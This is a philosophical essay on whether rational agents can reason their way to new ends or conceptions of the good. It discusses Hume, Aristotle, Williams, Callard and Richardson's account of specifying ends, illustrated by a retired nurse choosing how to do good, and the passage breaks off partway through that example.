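# Can a Rational Agent Form New Conceptions of the Good, or Are Its Ends Always Inherited?

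## Ends, deliberation and what "new" could mean

Practical reason is the human capacity to decide what to do by reflecting. People mostly use it with a goal already in mind, as when someone who wants to be in Leeds by noon works out which train to take. Philosophers have long disputed whether people can also use it to arrive at goals they never had before. Instrumentalism is the view that practical reasoning only finds means to ends supplied by upbringing, desire, past experience and tradition. On this view, reasoning can at most rearrange those ends. Opponents hold that a person can reason about the ends themselves, though they disagree considerably about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists among the subject's main problems the question of whether the norms of deliberation apply to our ends or only to our means.

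The answer also matters outside the theory of action. In *Justice as Fairness*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1985) rested the freedom of citizens partly on their capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" a conception of the good. He observed that people's conceptions of the good do change, usually slowly but sometimes rather suddenly. But he designed his theory to avoid disputes about the nature of persons, and he did not need to explain where the content of a revised conception comes from. His account is therefore compatible with the view that forming a conception of the good means choosing among conceptions that other people have supplied.

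### Ends, means and constituents

An end is something an agent pursues or aims at, and a means is whatever the agent pursues for the sake of an end. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel and military strategy at victory. Means can form chains. For example, the bridle-maker works for the rider, and the rider, in war, works for the general. Aristotle argued that these chains have to stop somewhere, since if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain". One person's chains can stop at many different ends.

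A final end is an end that an agent pursues for its own sake, whether or not it also serves something else. If a man sings in a choir because he loves singing, then singing is a final end for him, even if he is also glad that it gets him out of the house. Aristotle tests for final ends by asking whether we would still choose the thing if nothing came of it. He thought that honour, pleasure and virtue pass this test, although we also choose them for the sake of happiness, and that wealth fails because it is merely useful. He called an end "final without qualification" if we always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else, and he thought happiness fits this description best. The first, looser sense is the useful one for asking about new ends, because people plainly have many final ends in that sense and might acquire more.

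To call something a final end is to describe the agent who pursues it, which leaves open whether the thing is good and where its value lies. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separated the contrast between final and instrumental goods from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which philosophers often conflate. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains intrinsic value as value that depends on a thing's internal properties. Several philosophers have argued that some things have final value without intrinsic value. A daughter may treasure her mother's cheap watch for its own sake because her mother wore it. So a person could acquire a final end because her relation to an object changed, even if she found no new quality in it.

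Some things are parts, or constituents, of an end. Shopping for a dinner with old friends is a means to the dinner, but the talk round the table is a large part of the dinner itself. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, used this relation to explain how Aristotle could hold that we choose virtue both for itself and for the sake of happiness, or *eudaimonia*, which Ackrill glossed as something like the best possible life. Activities worth doing for themselves make up such a life, so one can pursue them both as ends in themselves and for the sake of that life.

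A conception of the good is an agent's more or less ordered view of which final ends make a life or a world good. Rawls also included attachments to other people and groups, and a religious, philosophical or moral view of the world that gives those ends and attachments their significance. A Quaker schoolteacher has a conception of the good if she puts her pupils before her career and worship before both, and can roughly explain why.

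### Deliberation

Deliberation is reasoning about what to do. A couple who weigh a better-paid job against living near an ailing parent are deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which a person, responsibly guided by her assessment of her reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. Its example is a student who came to Jean-Paul Sartre in occupied Paris and asked whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French in England. The student at least had a definite question. (Sartre doubted that reasoning could answer it.)

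Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends; a doctor, for example, does not deliberate whether to heal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may well have thought practical reasoning includes working out the constituents of a desired activity as well as selecting means, though a narrow reading makes him an instrumentalist. Bernard Williams, whom Hills quotes in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, called the results of such thinking "constitutive solutions" and gave the example of deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. If someone settles on cards with the neighbours, playing cards will be the entertainment, not a means of producing it later. Hills adds that deliberation of the kinds Williams listed can alter what motivates an agent, and can even make a desire disappear. Such deliberation does more than find means, but it falls well short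 of creating an end from nothing.

### A nurse who wants to do some good

Suppose a nurse has just retired after forty years on hospital wards. She has a pension, good health and free weekdays, and she wants "to do some good" but does not know what that would be. She cares about easing pain, doing difficult things competently and the company of people who work hard together, and she loves her garden. She is indifferent to many things that other people devote their lives to, such as rivers or old buildings.

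Aristotle noticed the same problem more generally. He wrote that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness, but people disagree about what happiness is, and the same man will identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. The nurse's "some good" is similarly unspecific. She is in a worse position than Sartre's student, who had two options to weigh. If reasoning is an attempt to answer a well-defined question, she cannot properly begin, and she will have to use some of her thinking to find a question she could answer.

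### What could be new about an end

Suppose that after some months she is restoring the polluted stream behind the hospital, and she cares about the stream for its own sake. Whether that end is new depends on what "new" means.

Many people restored streams before her, so her end is new to her but not to history. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, drew this distinction for ideas. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody had it before. In her example, a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, and she is creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Whatever is new in history is also new to its originator, so psychological novelty is the more basic notion, and it is the one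 that bears on what an agent can do. Historical novelty is useful mainly as evidence that an end was not copied, since the first person ever to hold it had nobody to copy, while a person whose end is merely new to her may have copied it from a neighbour. Even being first is relative to a community, as the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) pointed out in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, because one society may meet for the first time what another has long known.

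Boden was writing about ideas, but having an end also involves caring about something. The nurse has known all her adult life that some people restore streams, but this had not interested her before. Her end is new because she has come to care about restoring streams, and this need not have involved any new idea.

This complicates the question of whether her end is a recombination, meaning an end formed entirely from elements that she already valued or could already represent. If she planted a garden for hospice patients, she would be combining two things she already loved. The stream project recombines ideas she already had, since she could represent every element of it beforehand (the water, the rubbish, the volunteers with spades). But she had not previously valued one of those elements, the health of the stream itself, at all. Nearly any end that one could describe to a person in advance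 recombines ideas that person already has, so the objection that people only ever recombine is serious only if it concerns values.

Boden also described three ways people come up with something new. They combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. They explore a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thought, usually learned from their culture, and find thoughts it allows that nobody has yet had. And sometimes they transform the space, changing its rules so that they can think what was previously unthinkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) collects some of her examples. Dickens explored what English grammar already allowed when he heaped adjectives on Scrooge. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in its home key, which changed what counted as a possible piece of music.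 Boden compared exploring to turning off the motorway onto a lane already on the map, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway.

The hospice garden would be a combination. Sitting through the night with dying patients who have no visitors would be exploration, because the nurse has never considered it but would recognise it at once as the sort of thing she means by doing good. Caring about the stream takes a bigger change. She has to drop her rule of forty years that doing good means doing good to somebody, much as Schoenberg dropped the home key, and count a clean stream as good even if no person is better off.

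Wiggins, who put Boden's scheme into formal terms, found the line between exploring and transforming a conceptual space ill-defined. Let *U* be the set of all possible concepts, *R* the rules that mark off a conceptual space *C* within *U*, *T* the technique by which a particular thinker moves around, and *E* the rules by which she evaluates what she finds. A concept may lie inside *C* but beyond the reach of her *T*, in which case she needs a better technique, not a new space. Conversely, a change in *R* may add only one concept *c*, making the new space *C* ∪ {*c*}, and it is hard to see why that should outrank a brilliant find inside the old one. Wiggins also argued that transforming a space is exploring one level up, among possible sets of rules. Whatever the nurse comes to care about was therefore already a point in some larger space, which a sceptic about new ends might cite. But *U*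 contains every possible end, including those that nobody will ever adopt, so an end's being in *U* doesn't show that it was ever hers.

The part of the scheme that matters most for ends is *E*, the rules of evaluation. Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring broke with a chemistry that had allowed only chains of carbon atoms, but, as Wiggins notes, it was judged by the existing standard of whether the theory explained the data. A person who acquires a new final end, by contrast, seems to change her standard, since she now judges how things are going by something that did not count with her before. Wiggins left it to future work to explain how discoveries can change the rules of evaluation. Boden rightly observed that values differ between cultures, change over time and are hard to state, but this does not explain how anyone could reason her way to a new one.

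The nurse may have either made her end or discovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realists as holding that there are facts about what we have reason to do, prior to and independent of our deliberating. If they are right, the stream may have been worth caring for all along, and she has come to see that. Kantian constructivists deny that such facts exist independently and hold that agents construct them through their own willing, under principles that bind anyone who wills anything at all. The end can be new to her on either view, so we don't have to settle this dispute before asking whether people form new ends, although it does affect what counts as reasoning well about them.

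"Discover" has another meaning that poses more of a threat to novelty. The nurse might discover that she had loved teaching the student nurses for forty years. Then only her knowledge of the end is new. Rawls's theory leans toward this meaning. According to *Conception of the good* (2015), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, a person's conception of the good depends on the plan of life she would select with full information about the consequences of her choices and about her own preferences. Her plan, in the entry's words, "determines – or reveals" her conception. The choice of verb matters because a conception that is only revealed was already hers.

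### Novelty and rational authorship

To form a new conception of the good, a rational agent must meet two conditions. First, she must acquire a final end that she did not have before, with at least one constituent that she did not value before. Second, she must reach that end by reasoning, not through accident, manipulation or injury. We can call the second condition rational authorship.

Philosophers of creativity disagree about a similar requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several deny that a snowboarder has been creative if her tracks happen, unknown to her, to make a pleasing pattern from above. Others disagree, and Boden herself has called natural processes such as evolution creative. The requirement is easier to defend for ends, because it comes from the question and does not depend on any theory of creativity. Everyone accepts that people's ends change,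 and the question is whether reasoning can change them in this way.

Authorship cannot require the agent to foresee the new end, though. Maria Kronfeldner, whose work the same article discusses, argues that someone who could foresee the result of a creative process at the start would not need the process. Chance does not rule out authorship either. If a diverted bus happens to take the nurse past the stream, what she goes on to think about it need not be accidental. Boden similarly allowed that ideas can come together at random, but held that people value the combination only if they can find some intelligible link. She also saw that help can reduce the credit. If an adult had been talking around the subject with the girl and dropping in the key ideas, we might hesitate to call her remark creative. It is unclear how much prompting is too much. A nurse who takes up the stream because an enthusiastic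 friend persuades her is a borderline case.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. Suppose a small stroke leaves the nurse with a consuming passion for clocks, or a preacher wins her devotion to his cause by cutting her off from her friends and keeping her short of sleep for two weeks, or a drug given to her by mistake makes her care intensely about beetles. In each case she has a new final end, but none would count as an example of what reason can do.

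Authorship without novelty is just as easy to achieve. The nurse writes down what she cares about, telephones four charities, rules out the one that would need a car, and settles on sitting with the dying at the hospice. Her deliberation is hard to fault, but easing the suffering of sick people has been her end on every shift since she qualified, and she has found another place to pursue it. Someone might reply that she has also made "some good" definite. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation, argues that people can rationally specify their ends in this way, though it is debatable whether a specified end is a new one. The stream is the harder case because she would have to meet both conditions at once. The argument known as the continuity dilemma purports to show that she cannot: if caring about the stream follows from what she valued before, it is not new, and if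 it does not follow, it is unclear in what sense she reasoned her way to it.

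## Two arguments that reason cannot produce new ends

The continuity dilemma is the more recent of two arguments that reasoning cannot give anyone a new end. The older one comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and concerns the materials people have to think with. Hume made separate claims about where ideas come from and where ends come from, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Where ideas come from

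Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, divided the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are lively perceptions, such as seeing, loving, hating and desiring. Ideas are the fainter perceptions people have when they later think about those things. Hume held that every idea copies an earlier impression or consists of parts that do. In his view, thought can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or diminish what experience has supplied. The idea of a golden mountain, for example, combines the ideas of gold and a mountain. People can conceive of a virtuous horse because they know virtue from their own feelings and have seen horses.

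He gave two reasons for this. First, when we take an idea apart, however grand, we find simple ideas copied from something we once felt or perceived, and he invited doubters to produce an exception. Second, people who lack a kind of experience lack the ideas that go with it. A blind man has no notion of colours until someone restores his sight. Hume thought this held to a lesser degree for feelings, so that a selfish man cannot easily conceive of great friendship or generosity.

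Hume was writing about ideas in general, but his claim yields an argument about ends:

1. An agent can reason her way to an end only if she can form an idea of it.
2. All her ideas are copies of what she has felt or perceived, or combinations and alterations of such copies.
3. So any end she can reason her way to consists of materials that experience has already given her.

This might limit the selfish man, for example. If he cannot form an idea of what generous people find in generosity, he cannot weigh it against the things he already enjoys.

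Hume gave an exception to the second premise. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and someone lays out all the others in order from darkest to lightest. He will notice a gap, and Hume thought he could probably fill it from his own imagination. The missing shade is a simple idea, with no parts to combine, so he would not be recombining earlier ideas. Hume dismissed the case as too singular to justify changing his general maxim. Such cases may be less unusual among values, since a new concern is often close to several old ones. Someone who has tended gardens and patients may be able to imagine tending a stream. But the man can imagine the shade only because the neighbouring shades show where it belongs, so the exception does little to show that a person could form an end remote from everything they have cared about.

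Even without the exception, the conclusion is modest. The nurse could picture every element of the stream project long before she cared about it, so a limit on her ideas does not explain why she could not have reasoned her way to caring. Hume needed his claim about ends to explain that.

### Where ends come from

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry* on morals, imagined questioning a man about why he takes exercise. The man replies that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead have said that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, but there too the questions would run out. The argument has four steps:

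1. To give a reason for wanting something is to name some further thing that one wants it for.
2. A chain of such reasons cannot go on for ever.
3. So it ends in something that the person wants without having a reason to want it.
4. So reason cannot account for our ultimate ends, which appeal directly to our feelings.

Aristotle used a similar regress to show that there must be final ends. Hume went further because of his first premise, which is open to challenge. If a person can have a reason to want something other than wanting something else, then a chain could stop at an end that the person has good reason to hold. The regress also doesn't show that chains always stop at the same place. A man's reasons for exercising might end with avoiding pain this year and with the pleasure of running next year.

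Hume also supported his conclusion by comparing moral judgment with geometry. A geometer starts from known relations in a triangle and infers an unknown one. Someone deciding whether to help a brother or a benefactor must know all the relevant facts before he can approve of either course. Once he knows them, Hume argued, he has nothing left to work out by reason, and the approval that follows is a feeling. Nero knew every relevant fact when he had his mother Agrippina killed. People detest him for it because they feel something that he no longer felt, not because they have discovered another fact.

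Hume's claims about ideas and ends are independent. If he was right about ideas, reason might still use ideas from experience to show that a clean stream is worth wanting for its own sake. If he was wrong, and some people can conceive of ways of life wholly unlike anything they have met, they might still feel no desire to live that way. Of the conditions for forming a new conception of the good, the claim about ideas challenges novelty and the claim about ends challenges rational authorship.

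Hume's philosophy leaves room for new desires. He classed desires as impressions and held that impressions, unlike ideas, do not copy anything earlier. In the appendix he wrote that taste, his name for the faculty of sentiment, has a "productive faculty" and raises "in a manner, a new creation" by colouring objects with feelings. He could have agreed that the nurse's love of the stream was new while denying that reason had produced it.

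### Reasons that start from existing motives

In *Instrumentalism*, Christoph Fehige (2001) defends a moderate version of Hume's claim about ends. He argues that, apart from questions about how far we attain our ends, reason does not favour one end over another. On his definition, a person desires something if, when calm and imagining it vividly, she would be happier at the thought of it than at the thought of its opposite. A plumber absorbed in mending a tap still cares about his children, because the thought of their doing well would please him if he had it.

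Fehige argues from what makes a life go well. Sunshine cannot in itself make someone better off if she is wholly indifferent to it and to everything that comes with it, so he concludes that welfare must consist in pleasure or in getting what one wants. Pleasure alone is not enough, because if a writer struggles through her last illness to finish a book, and someone throws the typescript away the minute she dies, Fehige thinks that person has harmed her. Since people also desire their own pleasure, he takes welfare to be the fulfilment of desire. He then argues that it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself, so it is rational to do what one believes will best fulfil one's desires. A critic could resist this last step. The nurse may think that the stream deserves her mornings whether or not they do her any good, and it isn't obvious that acting on that thought would be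 irrational.

On Fehige's instrumentalist view, people can still have reason to change their desires. He says that a smoker has reason to try to lose his craving, because a life without it would contain less frustration. He thinks the only rational guide to such changes is how much desire they would fulfil. If the nurse decided that she would be better off with something absorbing to care about near home, and then managed to make herself care about the stream, she would have reasoned her way to a new final end. Fehige denies only that she could reason her way to caring about the stream on other grounds, such as its own worth.

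Fehige also considers the objection, which he attributes to Elijah Millgram, that new things keep making our old interests obsolete, so we have to learn new ones from experience. He replies that we can deal with novelties by asking how we would have felt if we had vividly imagined them, however hard that might be. He treats an example of Henry Richardson's similarly. A politician plans to help the homeless to impress voters, but as he thinks the plan over he comes to see how appalling their condition is. Using them for his campaign now disgusts him, and he wants to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson describes this as adopting a new final end, while Fehige holds that the politician has found out what his ends were all along.

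Fehige argues that the alternative makes desire mysterious, because it is hard to see how someone could really have desired a thing if he would stop desiring it after looking at it a little harder. This is a reasonable point about losing desires, but it is less persuasive about gaining them. On his definition, the nurse already desired the health of streams during the forty years when she was indifferent to them, as long as a vivid enough thought of one would have pleased her. If the thought would be vivid enough only after months of wading about with a spade, it is hard to distinguish imagining the stream from having the experiences that changed her.

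Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, also tied reasons to existing motives, though more loosely. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating from what he called her subjective motivational set. This set includes her desires, habits of evaluation, emotional reactions, loyalties and projects. Motives that rest on false beliefs do not count, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to add tonic to petrol he has mistaken for gin.

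Williams's main example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Williams argued that if there is such a reason, Owen must be able to act on it, so he would have to come to believe in it and be motivated by that belief. A moving speech could bring this about without his having thought the matter through correctly, so he would have to acquire the motive by deliberating rationally. But the family's claim is supposed to hold even if nothing in his present motives leads towards the army, and in that case he has nothing to deliberate from. Williams concluded that statements about reasons of this kind, which he called external, are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

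Williams did not think that the motivational set was fixed, though. He wrote that "the imagination can create new possibilities and new desires", and that there are no fixed boundaries on the way from rational thought to inspiration and conversion. He regarded this vagueness as a merit. His view therefore does not exclude new ends as such, and how much it excludes depends on what imagination may contribute. If imagination may add a great deal, perhaps even Owen could come to want to join the army by deliberating, and the restriction hardly matters. If it can only help people to see what their present motives favour, Williams's view is much closer to Fehige's. Agnes Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that the restriction leaves out a kind of reason, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has.

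### Tastes that never change

Economists have taken the argument from materials furthest. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that we treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. They then had to explain cases in which tastes seem to change. Alfred Marshall, for example, had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become.

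Their explanation was that people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. A music lover wants musical appreciation, *A*, and produces it from her listening time, *t*, and her stock of musical skill, *K*. If *Z* stands for everything else that she wants, the model is

*U* = *U*(*A*, *Z*), with *A* = *A*(*t*, *K*),

where *U* is her utility, a measure of how well she satisfies her preferences. Listening builds up *K*, and a higher *K* means that each hour yields more appreciation. Appreciation therefore becomes cheaper for her, and she consumes more of it while the function *U* stays the same.

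Suppose the retired nurse has ten free hours a week to divide between her garden and a friend's recordings of string quartets. Let *A* = *K* × *t*, let each hour in the garden produce one unit of *Z*, and let *U* = √*A* + √*Z*. She maximizes *U* by spending 10*K*/(1 + *K*) hours a week on music.

| Musical skill (*K*) | Hours needed per unit of appreciation | Hours of music | Appreciation (*A*) | Hours in the garden (*Z*) |
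|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | ¼ | 8 | 32 | 2 |

Her friends would say that she has fallen in love with music. According to the model, she wanted appreciation just as much when she was listening for two hours a week and has only become better at producing it. (These figures leave out the fact that listening today also builds skill for later, which lowers its real cost further, especially for the young.)

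Her hours increase partly because of the formula. With *U* = log *A* + log *Z*, she would listen for five hours a week no matter how skilled she became. Stigler and Becker accordingly predicted that listening time grows with exposure only if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that people want a lot more of it when it becomes easier to obtain. They explained heroin use by assuming the opposite effect on skill. Each dose reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, and if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

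It is hard to say what would count as evidence against this thesis. Stigler and Becker granted that nobody could prove it directly, and they wanted economists to judge it by whether it predicts behaviour better than the assumption that tastes change. One prediction is that a higher price will greatly reduce consumption of beneficially addictive things, such as music, but hardly affect consumption of harmful ones. But they also suggested using people's response to prices to tell the two kinds of addiction apart, and a response used to classify a case cannot also test the theory on that case.

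A fairer test would measure skill separately, perhaps by checking whether a listener can follow a fugue or recognise a theme in a new key. If her listening climbed for years while her skill, income and other demands on her time stayed the same, that would count against the model. A critic who can still hear everything in a quartet, has as much time and money as ever, and no longer wants to listen would also count against it. But if an economist inferred a hidden change in skill from the change in listening, no evidence could count against the model. A writer in Mises Daily, a periodical of the free-market Mises Institute, complained that Stigler and Becker had defined changes of taste out of existence. They came close to admitting this when they wrote that they had "partly translated" unstable tastes into facts about how households produce what they want. They also said they would welcome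 an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

A more basic difficulty is that *A* is in the nurse's utility function before she has heard any music. To treat the stream the same way, we would have to suppose that she wanted its health from the start, which is hard to believe, or that she wanted something more general, such as the satisfaction of looking after things. The second is more plausible, but it still allows for a new end. She may get a kind of satisfaction she already wanted from tending the stream, but only because she has come to care about the stream itself.

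### The continuity dilemma

Suppose that the argument from materials fails completely, and that people can think of anything and come to want anything. The continuity dilemma would still apply, because it concerns the step from old values to new ones. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets it out in order to answer it:

1. A value that someone acquires either follows rationally from values she already has or has no rational connection with them.
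2. If it follows from them, her old values already contained it, and it is not really new.
3. If it has no rational connection with them, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, and it is not her own work.
4. So nobody gives herself a new value.

Callard tests this on a person who comes to value something because she sees that it is the means to an end she already values. Suppose a nurse who values the comfort of hospice patients comes to value raising money from rich people because she sees that it is the means to that comfort. If she has no objection to fundraising, she has only worked out what her concern for the patients requires.

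Now suppose she used to despise flattering the rich. If she overcomes her contempt, this looks like a real change in her ends. But learning that the hospice needs money does not explain the change, since she could have given up on the hospice instead. If she changed because she cared about the patients more than she disliked fundraising, or because some other value settled the matter, then the change followed from values she already had. If nothing settled it, she embraced fundraising on a whim, and if she is a better person for it, that was luck.

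It doesn't help to suppose that she checks her values as a whole for inconsistencies. Callard imagines a woman who concludes that, given her feminist values, she ought to value a kind of political activism to which she is indifferent. She may still be indifferent to it after reaching this conclusion, and if she then works at caring about it more, she is carrying out commitments she already had. Callard makes a similar point about a banker whom Jean Hampton used as an example of "self-authorship". He left Wall Street to go to clown school, but he had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

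Callard grants that working out the implications of one's values can take years and change a person thoroughly, but she asks how the person acquired the values she started from. Sartre's student, torn between his mother and the Free French, might decide to devote his life to his mother. If he already cared deeply for her, we have to look further back for the origin of that value, and if he did not, his choice was arbitrary. The same question arises about each earlier self, and earlier selves are less and less able to create anything, until, as Callard puts it, "we run out of self altogether".

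She adapted the dilemma from an argument about free will. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) reasoned that people act as they do because of the way they are. To be truly responsible for their actions, they must therefore be responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects. That would require them to have chosen to be that way, using some principles of choice, *P1*, such as preferences, values or ideals. They would be responsible for *P1* only if they had chosen those principles using earlier ones, *P2*, and so on without end. Random events cannot end the regress, since nobody is responsible for those either. Strawson meant the kind of responsibility that would make sense of eternal reward and punishment. He said that people can change themselves in some respects, and denied only that doing so can make them ultimately responsible for how they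 are.

The regress therefore threatens ultimate responsibility more than it threatens new ends. To be ultimately responsible for her love of the stream, the nurse would need to have chosen everything she used in choosing it. Rational authorship requires only that she reached that love by reasoning, which she can do with values she did not choose, just as a composer can write a new tune without having invented the scale. This does not resolve the dilemma, because the sceptic can still ask whether the reasoning in any given step, however late in her life, added anything.

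The first premise is the weakest point. Callard denies that the two possibilities are exhaustive, because a learner's values can depend on those of the person she is trying to become. She thinks philosophers widely assume the opposite, and cites Robert Noggle's description of a self that develops by its own internal logic, with changes that are intelligible in light of what the person already cares about. His examples of changes that do not happen this way are sudden trauma and nefarious brain surgery. Philosophers often compare a developing self to Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea because they can never put it in dock. Callard agrees that nobody can step outside her own values to remake them. But sailors who never leave a rowing boat could still turn it into a trireme, if they don't have to replace each plank with one of the same shape. The comparison makes real change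 from within easier to imagine, though a sceptic can still ask whether each change followed from values the person already had.

The premise is persuasive partly because "follows from" can mean two things. If it means that the old values strictly require the new one, then plausibly whatever follows is not new. But then many values that do not follow have causes other than strokes or brain surgery. Dark clouds support the belief that it will rain without guaranteeing it, and a person's old values might support a new one in the same way. The nurse's respect for patient, skilled work may have made the stream a sensible thing to take up, though she would not have been inconsistent if she had never come to love it. If "follows from" also covers this weaker support, then what follows may be new, because a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence is not contained in it.

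A sceptic could reply that the part of the nurse's change that her old values supported was not new, and that the part they did not support was not her own work. To answer this, one would have to describe a case in which old values support a new one as a whole, and explain what the reasoning in it consists of.

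## How a vague end becomes a definite one

The most fully developed account of reasoning about ends is specification, in which a person makes a vague end definite by settling what would count as achieving it. This account draws a good deal on attempts to interpret Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends.

### What contributes to an end

Aristotle supported the remark with examples from skilled work. An orator, like the doctor, does not deliberate about his end, which is to convince his audience. In Jagannathan's translation (*The Labors of Wisdom*, 2017), such people set down an end and then examine "in what way and through what things" it will come about, until they reach something they can do themselves.

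The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "the things toward the end". In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher David Wiggins (1980; not the Wiggins who formalised Boden's scheme) argued that it covers both what causes an end, as a drug causes relief from pain, and what constitutes it. On this reading, a doctor who never asks whether to heal may still have to think about the end, by working out what health would amount to for a man of eighty-five with a weak heart. Wiggins held that Aristotle treated finding and specifying the end as an intellectual problem for practical wisdom. Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, similarly divides Aristotle's decision-making into three parts: an indeterminate end, the work of making it determinate in the case at hand, and the search for effective means to it.

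Other scholars think this overstates the role of deliberation. Aristotle also wrote that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the things toward it right, and Jessica Moss reads this literally. On her reading, people get their goals from a well-trained character, which belongs to the non-rational part of the soul, and use reason to work out how to reach them. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, replies that people need reason to discern which ends are good. Majithia (2006), in *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics*, agrees that reason is involved, but he thinks we grasp ends by wishing, a kind of rational intuition that resembles seeing, and not by deliberating. Callard, in an essay on Aristotle, compares the deliberator to a geometer who has to construct a square inside a circle. The geometer's end is fixed, and the difficulty is reaching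 it by legitimate steps.

Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, raised a different difficulty for Wiggins. If the virtues are constituents of the highest end, a person has no higher end to appeal to when two of them conflict, and can rely only on her appreciation of the situation. However we read Aristotle, anyone who deliberates about the parts of a good life needs some way to choose between them without consulting a further goal.

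Moss and Wiggins disagree partly about which mental activity Aristotle called deliberation. Even on Moss's reading, someone with a good but general goal has to get from it to a particular act. They differ more over where the general goal comes from, and specifying the goal does not explain its origin.

Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. One reason to agree with the title is that choosing between means usually involves other ends. Jagannathan gives the example of someone who wants to be in Prague and can go by train or plane. Either will get him there, so he has to decide by cost or convenience, which he also cares about. But he can compare these ends without changing any of them. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) imagines a critic who grants that we can deliberate about ends but calls this a purely verbal victory, because nobody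 has yet shown that deliberation which modifies ends can be rational. Specification is Richardson's answer to this critic.

### The definition

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, introduces the idea with the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. A commuter stuck in traffic might want this built at once, but the description is still too indefinite for anyone to build the system or bid to supply a part. The designers must first finish deciding what they want.

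Richardson defined specification as a relation between two ends or norms. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out his conditions. A norm *p* specifies a norm *q* if:

1. everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of *p* also satisfies the absolute counterpart of *q*;
2. *p* adds substantive clauses to *q*, and does not merely rearrange its logical form or make an exception to it;
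3. these clauses are relevant to *q*.

Richardson points out that the ends and norms we start from need not be absolute. Someone who resolves to be kind to strangers does not usually mean every stranger on every occasion. Under the narrowing condition, we set this looseness aside and compare the acts that would satisfy each norm's absolute counterpart, which is the norm read as strictly universal. If *S*(*p*) is the set of acts that would satisfy *p* on this reading, then *p* can specify *q* only if *S*(*p*) ⊆ *S*(*q*). Driving a neighbour to hospital is a way of helping a neighbour, so "drive my neighbours to hospital" can specify "help my neighbours".

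The requirement of substance excludes trivial ways of narrowing an end, such as merely adding an exception ("help my neighbours, except on Fridays"). According to Furlan, Richardson's substantive clauses concern such matters as what, where, when, why, how, by whom or to whom a person is to act, or how she is to pursue or conceive an end. The requirement of relevance excludes unrelated additions. "Help my neighbours and learn the accordion" covers fewer acts than "help my neighbours", but learning the accordion has nothing to do with helping them.

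Specifying an end adds content to it by ruling out some of what would have satisfied the original. Almost any dish will satisfy a diner who asks for food, but most will not satisfy one who asks for a mushroom omelette without butter. Every mushroom omelette is food, but nobody could deduce the request for an omelette from the request for food. This suggests a reply to the continuity dilemma, since the definite end falls under the vague one without following from it.

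### The nurse specifies her end in three rounds

The retired nurse starts with *to do some good*. She has always preferred working to attending meetings, so she first settles on *to do some good by practical work, on two fixed days a week*. This rules out joining the hospital's board or only giving money to a charity. It also conflicts with a promise she made to herself on her last shift never to be on a rota again. When she thinks about it, she realizes she had wanted most of the week to herself, so she narrows the promise to keeping five days free.

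Although a narrower end is usually harder to achieve, narrowing this one removes the conflict because the promise was not absolute. If she had meant never to have a fixed appointment again, five free days would not satisfy it. But she meant it loosely, as people usually mean such things. Each of the five days gives her the kind of free time she wanted, and the revised promise doesn't cover the other two.

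Next she considers sitting at night with dying patients who have no visitors. She would be good at it, but she would be alone, and she misses her colleagues on the ward more than anything else about her job. She therefore adds another clause: *to do some good by practical work, on two fixed days a week, alongside the same people*. This rules out the night sitting. She had also always taken her end of easing pain as a reason to go where sick people are, so she has to narrow it to easing pain when she meets it, for example when a neighbour hurts his back.

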